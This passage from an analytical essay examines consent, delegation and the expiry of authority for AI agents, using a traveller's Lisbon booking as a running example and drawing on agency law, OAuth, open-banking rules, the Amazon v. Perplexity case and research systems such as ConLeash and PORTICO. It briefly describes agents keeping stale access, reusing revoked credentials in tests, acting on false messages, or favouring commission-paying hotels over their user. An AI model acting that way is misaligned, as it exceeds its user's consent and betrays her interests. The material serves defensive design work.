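The researchers produced the correct answers for this test by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the results show that ConLeash applies its definition of a boundary consistently, but can't show that users would draw the boundary in the same place. The stated delay of 8.2 milliseconds per step covers only the rules. The language model needs another 4.69 seconds to describe each request, though Li and colleagues expect that preparing descriptions in advance would remove most of this.

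ConLeash's rules can't express time limits, such as "allow for today", an example Li and colleagues give. None of a rule's four parts covers purpose or an amount of money either. If Mara approved a search of her mailbox in March and ConLeash still had that rule in June, the same search would run without a prompt. ConLeash also couldn't distinguish paying for the hotel from paying for the museum pass, since both send her payment details to an outside website. She could have limited her approval to one website, but a travel site may sell both.

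Prohibitions have similar gaps. ConLeash could not enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", because its rules cannot tell internal from external email addresses. In the user study, it turned 45 of the participants' 48 prohibitions into working rules and failed on vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos".

### A record for the Lisbon trip

None of these systems could hold everything Mara said, but a record for her trip could borrow from several of them:

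| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Mara's words | "Book my trip to the Lisbon conference, 14 to 17 April, for under €900" |
| Goal | Travel to the conference and stay there |
| Mailbox | Search and read |
| Calendar | Read |
| Card | Pay airlines and hotels |
| Budget | All payments together must stay under €900 |
| Ends | 17 April, 23:59 |
| Anything not listed | Ask Mara |

Only the first entry and the budget come directly from her. The agent proposed the rest, including the end date, and she should confirm it before the agent starts. Suppose that she does, and that the agent has already paid €420 for the flight. The four later requests assume that it has also booked the hotel and nothing else:

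| Request | Budget | Date | Action and recipient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel for €390 | Passes, total €810 | Passes | Passes | Goes ahead |
| Museum pass for €60 | Passes, total €870 | Passes | Fails if a museum sells it, passes if a hotel does | Depends on the seller |
| Seat upgrade for €130 | Fails, total €940 | Passes | Passes | Software stops it |
| Itinerary to a colleague | No payment | Passes | Fails, because the record doesn't list sending | Agent asks |
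| Reading the mailbox in June | No payment | Fails | Passes | Needs a new yes |

The hotel passes every check, but so would a €390 hotel in Madrid, or one in Lisbon for the wrong week. To catch those errors, the record would need separate fields for the city and the nights, and the booking service would have to report both in a form that software can compare.

The museum pass is within the budget, so only the list of payees can block it. That list approximates Mara's purpose imperfectly. Many hotels sell tickets for local sights at the front desk, and the list would allow those purchases because the card issuer would see only a payment to a hotel. The list also blocks the train from the airport, which her request probably covers. Adding train companies would allow that journey, but also a day trip to Sintra. A longer list makes the record more accurate, but Mara would have to read it all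 before confirming.

Checking **the seat upgrade** takes simple addition, but someone has to keep the running total. McGuinness's draft limits each action separately and leaves running budgets to an experimental companion draft. With a maximum of €900 per action, the flight, the hotel and the upgrade would all pass, and Mara would pay €940. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, notes that a signed token alone can't enforce a budget shared by several copies of an agent. Each copy could see the same €90 left and spend it. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem for a trip where different agents book the flight and the hotel. Mara's card issuer is probably the best place to keep the total, because it sees every charge to the card. It would still need a rule for refunds and for deposits that a hotel holds for a few days.

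The record should also specify what the agent does when an action would exceed a limit. Yossif distinguishes hard constraints, which an action may never cross, from escalating ones, which return the decision to the person. If the upgrade is only for legroom, a refusal does no harm. But if the airline cancelled the flight and the cheapest replacement brought the total to €940, Mara would surely want the agent to ask her rather than refuse. The agent can't tell from "under €900" which kind of limit she meant.

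**Sending the itinerary** requires the agent to ask Mara first, since she gave it no permission to send mail. She could then allow messages to anyone at her employer. Software can reliably check the address, but it is harder to check whether the message is appropriate. A colleague sharing her taxi needs the arrival time but not the passport number that may appear in the booking confirmation. Software could catch the number using a sensitivity label like ConLeash's, but only if the number had already been marked as sensitive.

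The June search fails the check only because the record has an end date. The action is on the permitted list, and no other field rules it out. If the agent had read her mailbox on 10 April to plan a holiday in July, the search would have passed the check on every field, including the date. The end date prevents many uses outside the purpose because most of them come later, but it doesn't show which task a search belongs to while the record is still valid.

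### Why purpose still needs judgment

Dates, amounts and recipients' addresses are easy to check because they are in the request or the service can look them up. Running totals are almost as reliable if one party keeps the count. Categories such as "hotel" or "sensitive" depend on whoever assigned them, and in ConLeash a language model assigns most of them.

Purpose is different because it may not appear in the request. If the agent searches Mara's mailbox for the word "hotel" on 10 April, it may be looking for her Lisbon confirmation or comparing places for July. The mail provider receives the same request either way. The provider could ask the agent for its reason, but then it would be relying on the agent it is supposed to check. McGuinness treats verifying an agent's stated reasoning as a separate problem that neither tokens nor checks on individual actions solve.

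A second model could read the whole conversation and judge whether a step serves the trip. It would probably identify a museum pass as a doubtful case. But Yossif wants a check that gives the same answer whoever runs it, without consulting the agent, and two models may well disagree about the pass. Keeping Mara's own words in the record helps because a reviewer given only "pay hotels" cannot tell what the payments were for. Hossain and colleagues' experiment with approval prompts suggested that people benefit from having the user's words too.

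Such a judgment is safest when it can stop an action or refer it to Mara but can't permit anything the other fields rule out. Zhou and Zhang similarly describe the research system Task Shield as testing an action's relevance, by checking whether it contributes to the user's task, without itself granting authority. If a model wrongly accepts a museum pass from the hotel's front desk, the mistake costs Mara €60, but it can't take her spending past €900 or let the agent open her mailbox in June.

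## Passing authority on to other agents and services

The record for the Lisbon trip is written as if Mara's agent does all the work itself, but it may hand part of the job to another agent. For example, a booking agent run by another company could find the hotel and pay for it. Mara let her own agent use her card, but she may never have heard of the booking agent.

### Who may appoint a helper

Section 3.15 of the Restatement lets an agent in law appoint a subagent only if the principal has authorized this or has made it look as though she did. The agent is then responsible to her for what the subagent does. The rule exists because trusting one person doesn't mean trusting whoever that person picks. Parents who hire a babysitter they have known for years haven't agreed to leave their children with her roommate, even if the roommate is careful.

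The principal can agree by implication. Someone who asks a travel agent for a room in a distant town would expect him to go through a local agency if that is how people usually book there. By the same reasoning, Mara's request probably lets her agent use an established booking service. It is much less likely to let another company's agent search her mailbox, because she connected the mailbox to one particular product and nobody else needs to read it to book a room.

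The AI AGENT Act, the Senate bill that would also require agents to keep records, is stricter. The June discussion draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) would bar an agent from transferring a user's authority to another company's agent without her "express, specific, and revocable authorization". The second agent would owe her the same duties as the first, including a duty not to use her data for advertising. Implied consent to a booking service would therefore not be enough. This would stop companies from passing Mara's data around without her knowledge, but if she had to approve every service by name, she would get more of the prompts that people approve without reading. It is unclear whether one approval for "any established booking service" would count as specific.

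A hotel's own booking agent works for the hotel, so Mara's agent should treat it as the other side in a sale. Mara's agent can give it her card number to pay for a room, because she has already allowed her agent to pay hotels. But if the hotel's agent recommends a suite, Mara's agent should take that as a sales pitch and not as an instruction from her.

### Passing on €390 and nothing from the mailbox

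Software designers mostly try to limit how much authority an agent can pass on, and focus less on who receives it. Their rule, which security researchers call attenuation, is that a handover may narrow authority but never widen it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat each handover as a kind of contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". They want software to check those conditions whenever the agent acts, not only when it receives the authority.

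Suppose Mara's agent has paid €420 for the flight and now passes the hotel to a booking agent, which uses a payment service:

| | Mara's agent | Booking agent | Payment service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | All payments together under €900 | One hotel payment of at most €390 | One payment of €390 to the chosen hotel |
| Mailbox | Search and read | No access | No access |
| Calendar | Read | No access | No access |
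| Information about Mara | Whatever the trip requires | Name, dates and a single-use card number | Name and the same card number |
| Ends | 17 April, 23:59 | 3 March, 18:00 | After one payment |

If A₀ is the set of actions Mara has permitted her agent, A₁ the set it passes to the booking agent, and A₂ the set that reaches the payment service, then

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀.

If a booking agent makes a mistake or a criminal takes it over, it can cost her at most €390, and it can't open her mail.

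If someone else takes the room and the cheapest alternative costs €410, the booking agent can't pay for it. Mara's agent can raise the booking agent's limit without asking her, because the total would be €830. If the alternative cost €480, the total would be €900, which is not under Mara's limit, so only she could approve it. A chain of agents therefore needs a way to send a request back to the nearest party with enough authority to grant it.

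But narrowing checks each handover separately, so Mara's agent could give €390 to each of two booking agents without breaking the rule. Catching the second booking would require a running total.

An agent can also pass on information without passing on access. Mara's agent might read in her mail that she is recovering from a knee operation and ask the booking agent for a room near the elevator "because of her surgery". The booking agent now has information about her health, although it never had access to her mailbox. Mara's agent could have asked for the room without mentioning the surgery. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so an agent that is allowed to read a document is not necessarily allowed to send it to anyone. They also want any limit on who may receive information to keep applying to every later agent and tool.

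A small budget also doesn't make the booking agent loyal to Mara. It could stay under €390 and still pass over a better hotel for one that pays it a commission. The legal rule determines who may act for Mara, and narrowing limits how much they can do. A chain of agents can easily satisfy one and break the other, so I expect users to need both.

### What current standards support

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a survey commissioned by the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. According to the survey, OAuth works well when one organization controls all the systems and the user is present, as when a company's agent uses the company's own tools. It may fall short when an agent works across organizations or without supervision.

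Some of the technology for passing authority along a chain already exists. An "on-behalf-of" token names both the user and the agent, so a hotel could see that Mara gave the authority and that her agent used it. Many agents instead act as if they were the user, which makes it hard to tell later who did what. An agent can use Token Exchange, an OAuth extension, to ask the authorization server for a narrower token to give to a subagent. This keeps control in one place but delays each handover. Other token formats let the agent narrow a token itself, which is faster but makes the authority harder to take back.

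The harder problem is checking authority at the end of the chain. According to South, the hotel's system should be able to verify the whole path back to Mara, not just the credentials of the last agent. This is difficult when the agents belong to different companies. The Decentralized Identity Foundation describes a simpler case without AI. Bob has permission to read Alice's file on her machine and wants to let Carol, who uses a third machine, read it too. New problems arise if Bob's and Carol's machines don't recognize each other's accounts. The foundation considers such problems far more difficult with AI agents, partly because agents are less stable than people and their accounts.

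Ibrahim and Li add that OAuth handles chains of delegation poorly. If a coding agent gives a task to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf, OAuth needs several nested tokens, whose contents can't change once a server has issued them. They propose keeping a graph of who has delegated what to whom and checking it at each request, in addition to an organization's existing access rules. They support this with proofs and with speed tests on large synthetic sets of rules, so it remains to be seen how well it works with real agents from competing companies.

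Agent2Agent is the counterpart of the Model Context Protocol for messages between agents, and it lets agents from different vendors find and contact each other. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed the evidence up to the end of August and concluded that these protocols make systems compatible but "do not establish trustworthy delegation". Mara's agent could use Agent2Agent to send the booking agent a correctly formatted request without having a good reason to rely on that agent.

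### One agent, several people

So far every agent in the chain has worked for Mara alone. Teams also put agents into group chats and shared codebases, where the members often have different permissions. South found no popular protocol that supports sharing an agent this way.

Suppose Mara's team adds an agent to its group chat. Mara is allowed to open the department's salary file, but her colleague Tom isn't. If the agent has the combined rights of everyone in the chat, Tom can get the salaries by asking the agent. If it has only the rights that all members share, it can't help Mara with anything that involves the file. Using the rights of whoever is asking works in a private conversation, but in the group chat Tom can read the answer to Mara's question. The agent would have to check who is asking before it opens the file, and check who can read the chat before it replies.

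Members can also give a shared agent conflicting instructions. If Mara's manager tells it to book a better hotel, that may settle the matter when the company is paying, but not when the agent would charge Mara's own card, because the manager can't consent for her.

Withdrawing consent is also more complicated when several people have authorized the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called VERA, which keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent line of authorization remains valid. That makes sense for the agent itself, since Tom should be able to keep using it after Mara leaves the project, but his permission shouldn't let the agent keep its access to her mailbox.

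### When the website's owner says no

Mara can consent only for herself. She can let an agent log in to her account with a shop, but the account is on the shop's computers, and the shop may not want agents there. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, is about this conflict.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was deploying agents to log in to customers' accounts without telling Amazon. Comet did not send a signal that would have identified the assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

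In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, the customers' consent did not help Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold and then vacated it on 4 August.

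The main question in the appeal was who was accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that it never accessed them. The browser on the customer's computer loads the page, and the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the access is Perplexity's, because the assistant navigates the shop by itself under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Amazon relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to generate messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to share them.

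Writing for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) sided with Perplexity. He wrote that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed without discussion that the company had access. Smith also noted that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

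The companies also disagreed about what was good for customers. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option and that it created security risks, but the court found the evidence for both weak. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Perplexity told the court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements.

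Amazon then asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to review the decision, arguing that the judges had used the wrong standard of review and that their ruling should not dominate an area with so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep the assistant out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling, which sent the case back to the district court, therefore stands.

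Perplexity won, but the court did not decide whether a customer's permission can override a website's refusal, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Smith limited the ruling to the evidence in this case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon might therefore close the account of a customer who uses an agent in breach of those terms, even if she is not helping anyone commit a crime.

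Likewise, Mara's consent settles what the agent may do with her card, but it doesn't oblige a hotel to deal with the agent. If the hotel's website bans automated bookings, the agent should tell her and let her book the room herself, and it shouldn't pose as a human customer. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let agents prove their identity to websites. South hopes this will help sites admit responsible agents while restricting anonymous ones. But agents that identify themselves would also be the easiest to block, which gives their makers a reason not to use the standard unless websites have to let them in.

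### A right to delegate

Some people want the law to require that. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use the privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke this authority, and the proxy may do only what she could do on the site herself.

Zhang and Xu's economic model compares three ways of allocating control. If platforms can block any agent, users and developers invest too little, because a platform can shut them out after they have done the work. If users can send any agent they like, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to other people. Zhang and Xu favor the third arrangement, in which a platform must admit agents that meet certified standards for things like security and record-keeping, and may refuse the rest. Their simulations use illustrative numbers,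 so they demonstrate the argument but don't estimate the size of the benefits.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues for a strong presumption against blocking an authenticated agent whose user is entitled to the service. A platform shouldn't be able to dictate which browser a customer uses, and the paper applies the same principle to agents. Platforms may stop a customer from lending her access to another person, but the paper distinguishes that case because the other person might have become a paying customer, whereas an agent gets no private benefit from what it reads. That seems right about the software, but less so about the company behind it, which may compete with the platform or profit from the data.

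The AI AGENT Act would turn a version of this right into law. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Users could choose an agent to act for them on large platforms "on the same terms as a user". The Office of Senator Mark Warner's (2026) summary of the draft lists travel booking among the tasks users could delegate. Companies that offer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Under the June draft, platforms could turn away unregistered agents and any that repeatedly facilitate fraud.

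The bill might not have settled Amazon's dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill gives agents a separate way to access platforms and does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser, as Comet's assistant does. The bill also doesn't specify when an agent's actions legally bind the user, or who bears the loss if an agent exceeds its authorization. The June draft covers only platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, so a big booking site might have to admit Mara's agent while a small hotel in Lisbon could still refuse it.

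## Setting when consent lapses

Mara gets home from Lisbon on 17 April, 46 days after she asked her agent to book the trip. The agent then has no reason to read her mail or charge her card for that trip, but its tokens may keep working for months. Lingering authority is access that outlasts the reason for granting it. Mara could end it by withdrawing her consent, but she may well forget. Her consent can also lapse, meaning it ends without her doing anything. It could lapse on a set date, when the task is complete, when circumstances change, or after the access has gone unused for a long time.

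### How authority ends in agency law

Section 3.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) lists the ways an agent in law can lose his authority. He and the principal can agree to end it, or either can end it by telling the other. It ends if one of them dies or if the principal loses the mental capacity to do the act herself. Under section 3.09, it also ends when he "should reasonably conclude" from what has happened that she would no longer agree.

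If nobody has set a term, the traditional rule is that authority ends after a reasonable time. A travel agent whom Mara asked in March to book a trip for April could hardly claim in October to still be authorized. The rule works for people because they have a similar sense of how long a job takes. For software, someone has to define the reasonable time as a set period or tie it to an event.

A principal's death ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. Loss of capacity ends it only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. These rules protect an agent who keeps working in good faith. They would also let an AI agent keep acting for a long time, because relatives are unlikely to think of telling it. If Mara died on 20 March, her agent might find condolence messages in her mailbox and still check her in for her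 flight. An end date would stop the agent even if nobody informed it.

Ending authority when the principal loses capacity can leave her without help when she most needs it. Section 3.08 therefore allows a written document to keep the authority in force, or to start it only then. Lawyers call this a durable power of attorney, and people often sign one so that a relative can pay their bills if they develop dementia. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act makes powers of attorney durable by default. Once the principal loses capacity, though, she can no longer supervise the person she chose and may no longer be able to revoke the power.

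Making every permission expire quickly is not always safe. Suppose Mara's father lets an AI agent pay his electricity bill and then has a serious stroke. If the permission has to be renewed every 90 days and he can't renew it, the payments will stop. Since software can't be a legal agent, he would do better to give Mara a durable power of attorney while he is well. She could then decide whether to keep using the AI agent for his bills.

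### A fixed date

An expiry date is the simplest rule for ending consent. Any service can compare it with the clock, and nobody has to judge whether the task is finished. A date also helps people who deal with the agent. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority, so if Mara and her travel agent had agreed that he would stop on 17 April, a hotel that didn't know this could still hold her to a booking he made in May. If he had used a payment mandate with a visible expiry date, the hotel could hardly claim it didn't know.

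It is hard to decide how long consent should last. Regulators have had to do this for open banking, in which people let outside firms read their bank accounts, for example to run a budgeting app. EU law requires strong customer authentication, such as a password plus a code on a phone, whenever a customer accesses an account online, even through one of these firms. The European Banking Authority (EBA) thought in 2016 that requiring this at every visit would ruin the firms' business, according to its *Final Report on draft RTS amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022). The EBA therefore let banks skip the check if the firm saw only balances and recent transactions, and if the customer authenticated at the first visit and at least every 90 days after that.

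Banks did not have to use this exemption. Some asked customers to authenticate every 90 days, some more often, and some at every access. A customer with accounts at several banks had to do this with each of them, on different days. Services that fetch data while the customer is away, such as online accounting, could not work properly with the strictest banks.

In October 2021 the EBA proposed making the exemption mandatory for access through outside firms and extending the period to 180 days. It received 1,278 responses. Some respondents wanted to keep 90 days, because a longer period gives a fraudster more time. Others wanted a year or more, or no renewal at all. Those who favored a year argued that the risk of fraud was low and that firms could build customer loyalty before the first renewal. The loyalty argument is about what firms want, and a regulator might reasonably see it as a reason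 for earlier renewal. The EBA settled on 180 days, partly because banks can demand authentication at any time if they have objective reasons to suspect fraud. The European Commission published the change in August 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending the RTS as regards the 90-day exemption* (2022).

The UK kept the 90 days but changed what the customer has to do. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, describes the change in *Strong Customer Authentication*. If a bank adopts the exemption, its customers don't have to log in again when they use an outside firm, but the firm must obtain their explicit consent at least every 90 days.

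When Mara authenticates, her bank learns that she is the account holder, but not whether she still wants the budgeting app. The UK's question about renewed consent is closer to the one her agent should ask about her mailbox, but the firm asking it usually benefits if she says yes.

It seems clear that services lose customers when consent has to be renewed, but it is unclear how many. Duncan (2021), in *FCA 90-day rule change 'huge win' for Open Banking industry*, quotes the FCA's summary of feedback on the old 90-day rule, which mentions "high customer drop-out rates". The UK's business ministry thought the rule drove away even engaged consumers, according to the consultancy Curinos' *FCA to overturn 90-day Open Banking quagmire*. After the reform, an industry commenter on the FCA's April 2026 plans, in Credit Connect's *FCA outlines new open finance measures*, still blames the 90-day rule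 for friction and drop-off.

Many of these complaints come from firms that lose money when customers leave. The complaints also don't distinguish customers who wanted the service but gave up on the renewal from those who no longer wanted it. The rule worked as it should for customers who no longer wanted the service, but the ministry's remark about engaged consumers suggests that the number who wanted it and gave up was too large to ignore.

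People may also renew consent without thinking. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes an earlier system at a consumer technology company that locked users out until they accepted the latest terms of service. The median user spent less than four seconds on the screen. Terms of service are long and people expect to accept them, so a specific question might prompt more thought. Mara would probably think before answering "You last used mailbox access for your Lisbon trip. Keep it?"

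A lapse does less harm if people can easily undo it. The EU's new payment rules require dashboards where customers can monitor, withdraw or re-establish the access they have given, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. A customer who lets a connection expire by accident could restore it in one place. The agreed text of the rules came out on 23 April 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026).

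The UK's rules may also change. The government plans to take the authentication requirements out of the technical standards so that the FCA can write parts of them into its own rules, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and PSR joint response to HMT's 2024 recommendations*. The government's July 2026 consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, also asks whether the provisions on authentication and consent to payments need updating for AI agents.

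The GDPR sets no time limit on consent. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent advise companies to refresh it at appropriate intervals. How long consent lasts depends on the context, what the person originally agreed to and what she expects. The company therefore has to choose a period and justify it.

Open banking needed a somewhat arbitrary time limit on consent because the use of a budgeting app has no natural end. The debate over 90 and 180 days was about fraud, convenience and competition, and hardly about how long a customer's purpose lasts. Mara's purpose has a known end, which is a better guide to when her consent should lapse than either number.

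### The end of the task

Consent given for a task should normally end with the task. Chen and colleagues imagine Diana, who asks the agent on her computer to clean up her downloads folder. They think the agent should get permission to delete files in that folder only, and should lose it automatically once the job is done. This is harder with online services, because OAuth's standard procedure cancels one token at a time. A company that wants to end all access granted for a task has to keep its own list of that task's tokens. The Missions in McGuinness's draft would link the tokens to the task.

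A finer version of the rule ends access when part of a task is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that does this for coding agents. It sits between the agent and its tools and works from a written contract, which lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later and what it may never use.

In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout, a limit on how long a program waits, to a file called `api.py`. The change also affects a second file, `serialization.py`. The task then goes like this:

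1. The agent starts with access to `api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues temporary credentials for reading and editing that file.
4. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
5. PORTICO cancels the credentials. If the agent tries to use them again, PORTICO refuses.

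The agent can't keep its access by writing that it still needs the file. PORTICO acts only on events from trusted sources, such as a test PORTICO ran, a signal from the software managing the task, or a decision by a person. The agent can regain access only after a new event from one of these sources.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never cancelled it. In ten runs, both versions completed the task, and the agent then tried to reread the file. PORTICO refused every time, while the other version always allowed it. In six prepared cases, a script tried to use old credentials to write to a file. PORTICO blocked every attempt and the other version blocked none. Six further cases with a live model, covering file changes, version control and network access, had the same result.

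These perfect scores are unsurprising, since a system that cancels credentials ought to reject them. Santos-Grueiro describes the six prepared cases as a check that the software follows its own protocol. In the live cases, the model was told to reuse its old access, so they don't show how often agents would do this unprompted. They do show that an agent can finish its work within the rules and still hold access that someone could exploit afterwards.

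PORTICO left more work unfinished than the alternatives did. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools, though the fixed list sometimes let the agent stray outside the task, which PORTICO never did. In a separate test on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version that never cancelled access completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no trusted way to reopen it, and some agents failed to ask again. Santos-Grueiro argues that an incomplete task is at least visible, whereas nobody notices stale access. That is fair, but a user who gets an unfinished task one time in four will probably switch the protection off.

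Someone also has to write the contracts, and the study did not measure how much work this takes. Ending access also does not remove what the agent has already learned. After PORTICO closes a file, the file's contents may still be in the conversation. Similarly, ending the agent's access to Mara's mailbox on 17 April would not delete her passport number from its memory.

Coding tasks suit this approach because a passing test is a fairly clear sign that a piece of work is done. Mara's trip is harder to judge because it could count as complete when the airline confirms her booking, when she leaves or when she returns, and these events are weeks apart. Whichever event ends her agent's authority should also end any authority the agent has passed on to others. Similarly, under the Indian Contract Act of 1872, when a human agent's authority ends, so does that of any subagent he appointed.

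Some tasks never finish. If Mara wants a list of urgent messages every morning, completion can't end her consent, so she has to rely on another trigger.

### A change of circumstances

Suppose the organizers write on 20 March that the conference has moved to Porto, and the agent has booked Mara's flight but not her hotel. Under section 3.09, a human agent who read that message would lose his authority to book a room in Lisbon, because he should realize that she no longer wants one. He would lose it even though her end date was still four weeks away and she had not withdrawn her consent.

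That does not give him authority to book a room in Porto. A change of circumstances can end a permission, but whether Mara's original yes covers the new city is a question of scope. She named Lisbon, and her flight goes there, so the agent should ask her what to do about both bookings.

Section 3.09 depends on a guess about what the principal would say. As the museum pass showed, such a guess is a poor basis for doing something without asking, but it can be enough to end a permission because wrongly stopping does less harm. If the agent stops and Mara had some reason to visit Lisbon anyway, she has to answer a message and perhaps loses a few hours. If it wrongly guesses that she still agrees, it spends €390 on a room in the wrong city. Stopping also returns the decision to her.

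Some changes end an agent's authority regardless of what the principal wants. LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship* describes a dealer who sells weapons through an agent. If Congress bans private sales of those weapons, the agent's authority to sell them ends automatically. Selling a house would have a similar effect. In a draft by Chen and colleagues, Bob has a home agent that turns on his bedroom lights at seven on weekdays. If Bob sold the house, he could no longer permit anyone to operate its lights. The agent might not know about the sale, and OAuth has no standard command for cancelling all of an agent's permissions at once.

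The main drawback of this trigger is that the agent has to notice the change. Mara's agent could check the facts the trip depends on just before each payment, and the organizers' latest message would be enough to confirm the city and dates. This would be more proportionate than reading all her mail every day, which would be far more intrusive than booking the trip.

The agent may also overreact and treat a change of keynote speaker as a reason to stop. And someone could send it a false message about Porto. That would do little harm if a reported change can only make the agent pause and ask Mara, but it would be much more dangerous if the agent responded by cancelling her flight.

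### Replacing the model

Companies regularly replace the models their agents run on. The agent Mara gave her consent to on 2 March may be running on a different model by the time she flies. Whether she needs to consent again depends partly on what she consented to.

Under agency law, a human agent's authority ends when he dies, because the principal chose that person. An organization keeps its authority until it ceases to exist or loses its powers, so a travel agency can give Mara's booking to another employee. Her AI agent seems more like the travel agency, because she signed up for a company's product and probably expects the company to update it.

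Kadaboina takes a stricter view of a related case, in which an agent accepts another service's terms on a person's behalf. If the agent's model is replaced, the new model may interpret a ban on "aggregating" data differently from the old one. The earlier acceptance is then poor evidence that the agent understands what it has to do. Kadaboina proposes that each record of acceptance include a fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and settings. If the fingerprint changes, the agent would have to evaluate every clause again before using the service.

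This proposal is about the agent's own agreement to a contract, so it doesn't directly show that Mara has to consent again. Software can reread terms after every update without tiring, but she can't. The fingerprint is also so sensitive that it changes with the agent's standing instructions or even the setting that controls how random its answers are. And the agent reports its own fingerprint, which the other service can't independently verify.

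But Kadaboina also lets each service choose what ends an acceptance. A financial service could require renewal after any change to the agent, while a low-stakes service could ignore such changes. The same flexibility would help with Mara's consent. If her card issuer enforces the €900 limit, the limit holds whichever model the agent uses. But whether a museum pass counts as part of her trip depends on how the model interprets her words. The more a permission relies on the model's judgment, the stronger the case for asking for consent again when the model changes.

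Asking Mara to renew her consent after every update would still be a mistake. "We have replaced the model" gives her almost nothing to decide on, and she would soon dismiss the message by habit. It would be more useful for the company to test the new model on requests like hers and ask only if it would go further than the old one did. The need to ask is clearer when the agent gains new tools, because consent she gave when it could only search her mail should not cover sending it.

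### Disuse

A permission can also end because nobody has used it for a while. Since 2020, Android has been able to take back an app's access to things like the camera and location if the user hasn't opened the app for a few months. The reasoning is that the user has probably forgotten the app and loses little when an unused permission disappears. Unlike a renewal every 90 days, this rule doesn't bother people who still use the service.

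Automatic expiry works badly for things people do rarely. Someone who uses an agent once a year for her tax return would have to reconnect everything each time. That may be worth the trouble, since it closes access to her bank records for the other eleven months, but discovering in an emergency that the agent can no longer reach her doctor's office would be worse.

It is also less obvious what counts as use with AI agents. An app that nobody opens mostly sits idle, while an agent may check a mailbox every night without its owner asking. If those checks count as use, the agent can keep its access indefinitely by reading often. The time until the permission lapses should therefore be counted from the last time Mara asked for something that needed it. A standing instruction, such as the list of urgent messages, could count as a request as long as she opens the list.

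Each permission also needs its own expiry timer. If one timer covered the whole agent, a user who asked about the weather would extend the agent's access to her payment card.

Even with these refinements, a disuse limit takes a long time to end consent. If Mara last used the agent's mailbox access on 17 April and the limit is 90 days, the access lasts until 16 July, so the agent could still read her mail in June. A disuse limit makes more sense as a fallback for permissions that have no better end point.

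### An end for the Lisbon trip

For Mara's trip, the choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose the agent finishes booking on 3 March:

| When access ends | Last day | Days left after the trip | Can it read her mail in June? | Can it respond if the airline cancels on 14 April? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year after her yes | 2 March next year | 319 | Yes | Yes |
| After 180 days | 29 August | 134 | Yes | Yes |
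| After 90 days | 31 May | 44 | No | Yes |
| At the end of the trip | 17 April | 0 | No | Yes |
| When booking is complete | 3 March | 0 | No | No |

The 90-day limit prevents the June search only by luck. If Mara had made her request one day later, the access would have lasted until 1 June. The limit also lets the agent search her mailbox in May for summer holiday ideas.

The risk depends on more than the number of days a permission lasts. If the card issuer keeps the running total, the agent has less than €90 left to spend after the flight and the hotel, however long the card permission lasts. The mailbox token has no such limit, and it gives access to more with every message she receives. If only one of the two could end early, it should be the mailbox token.

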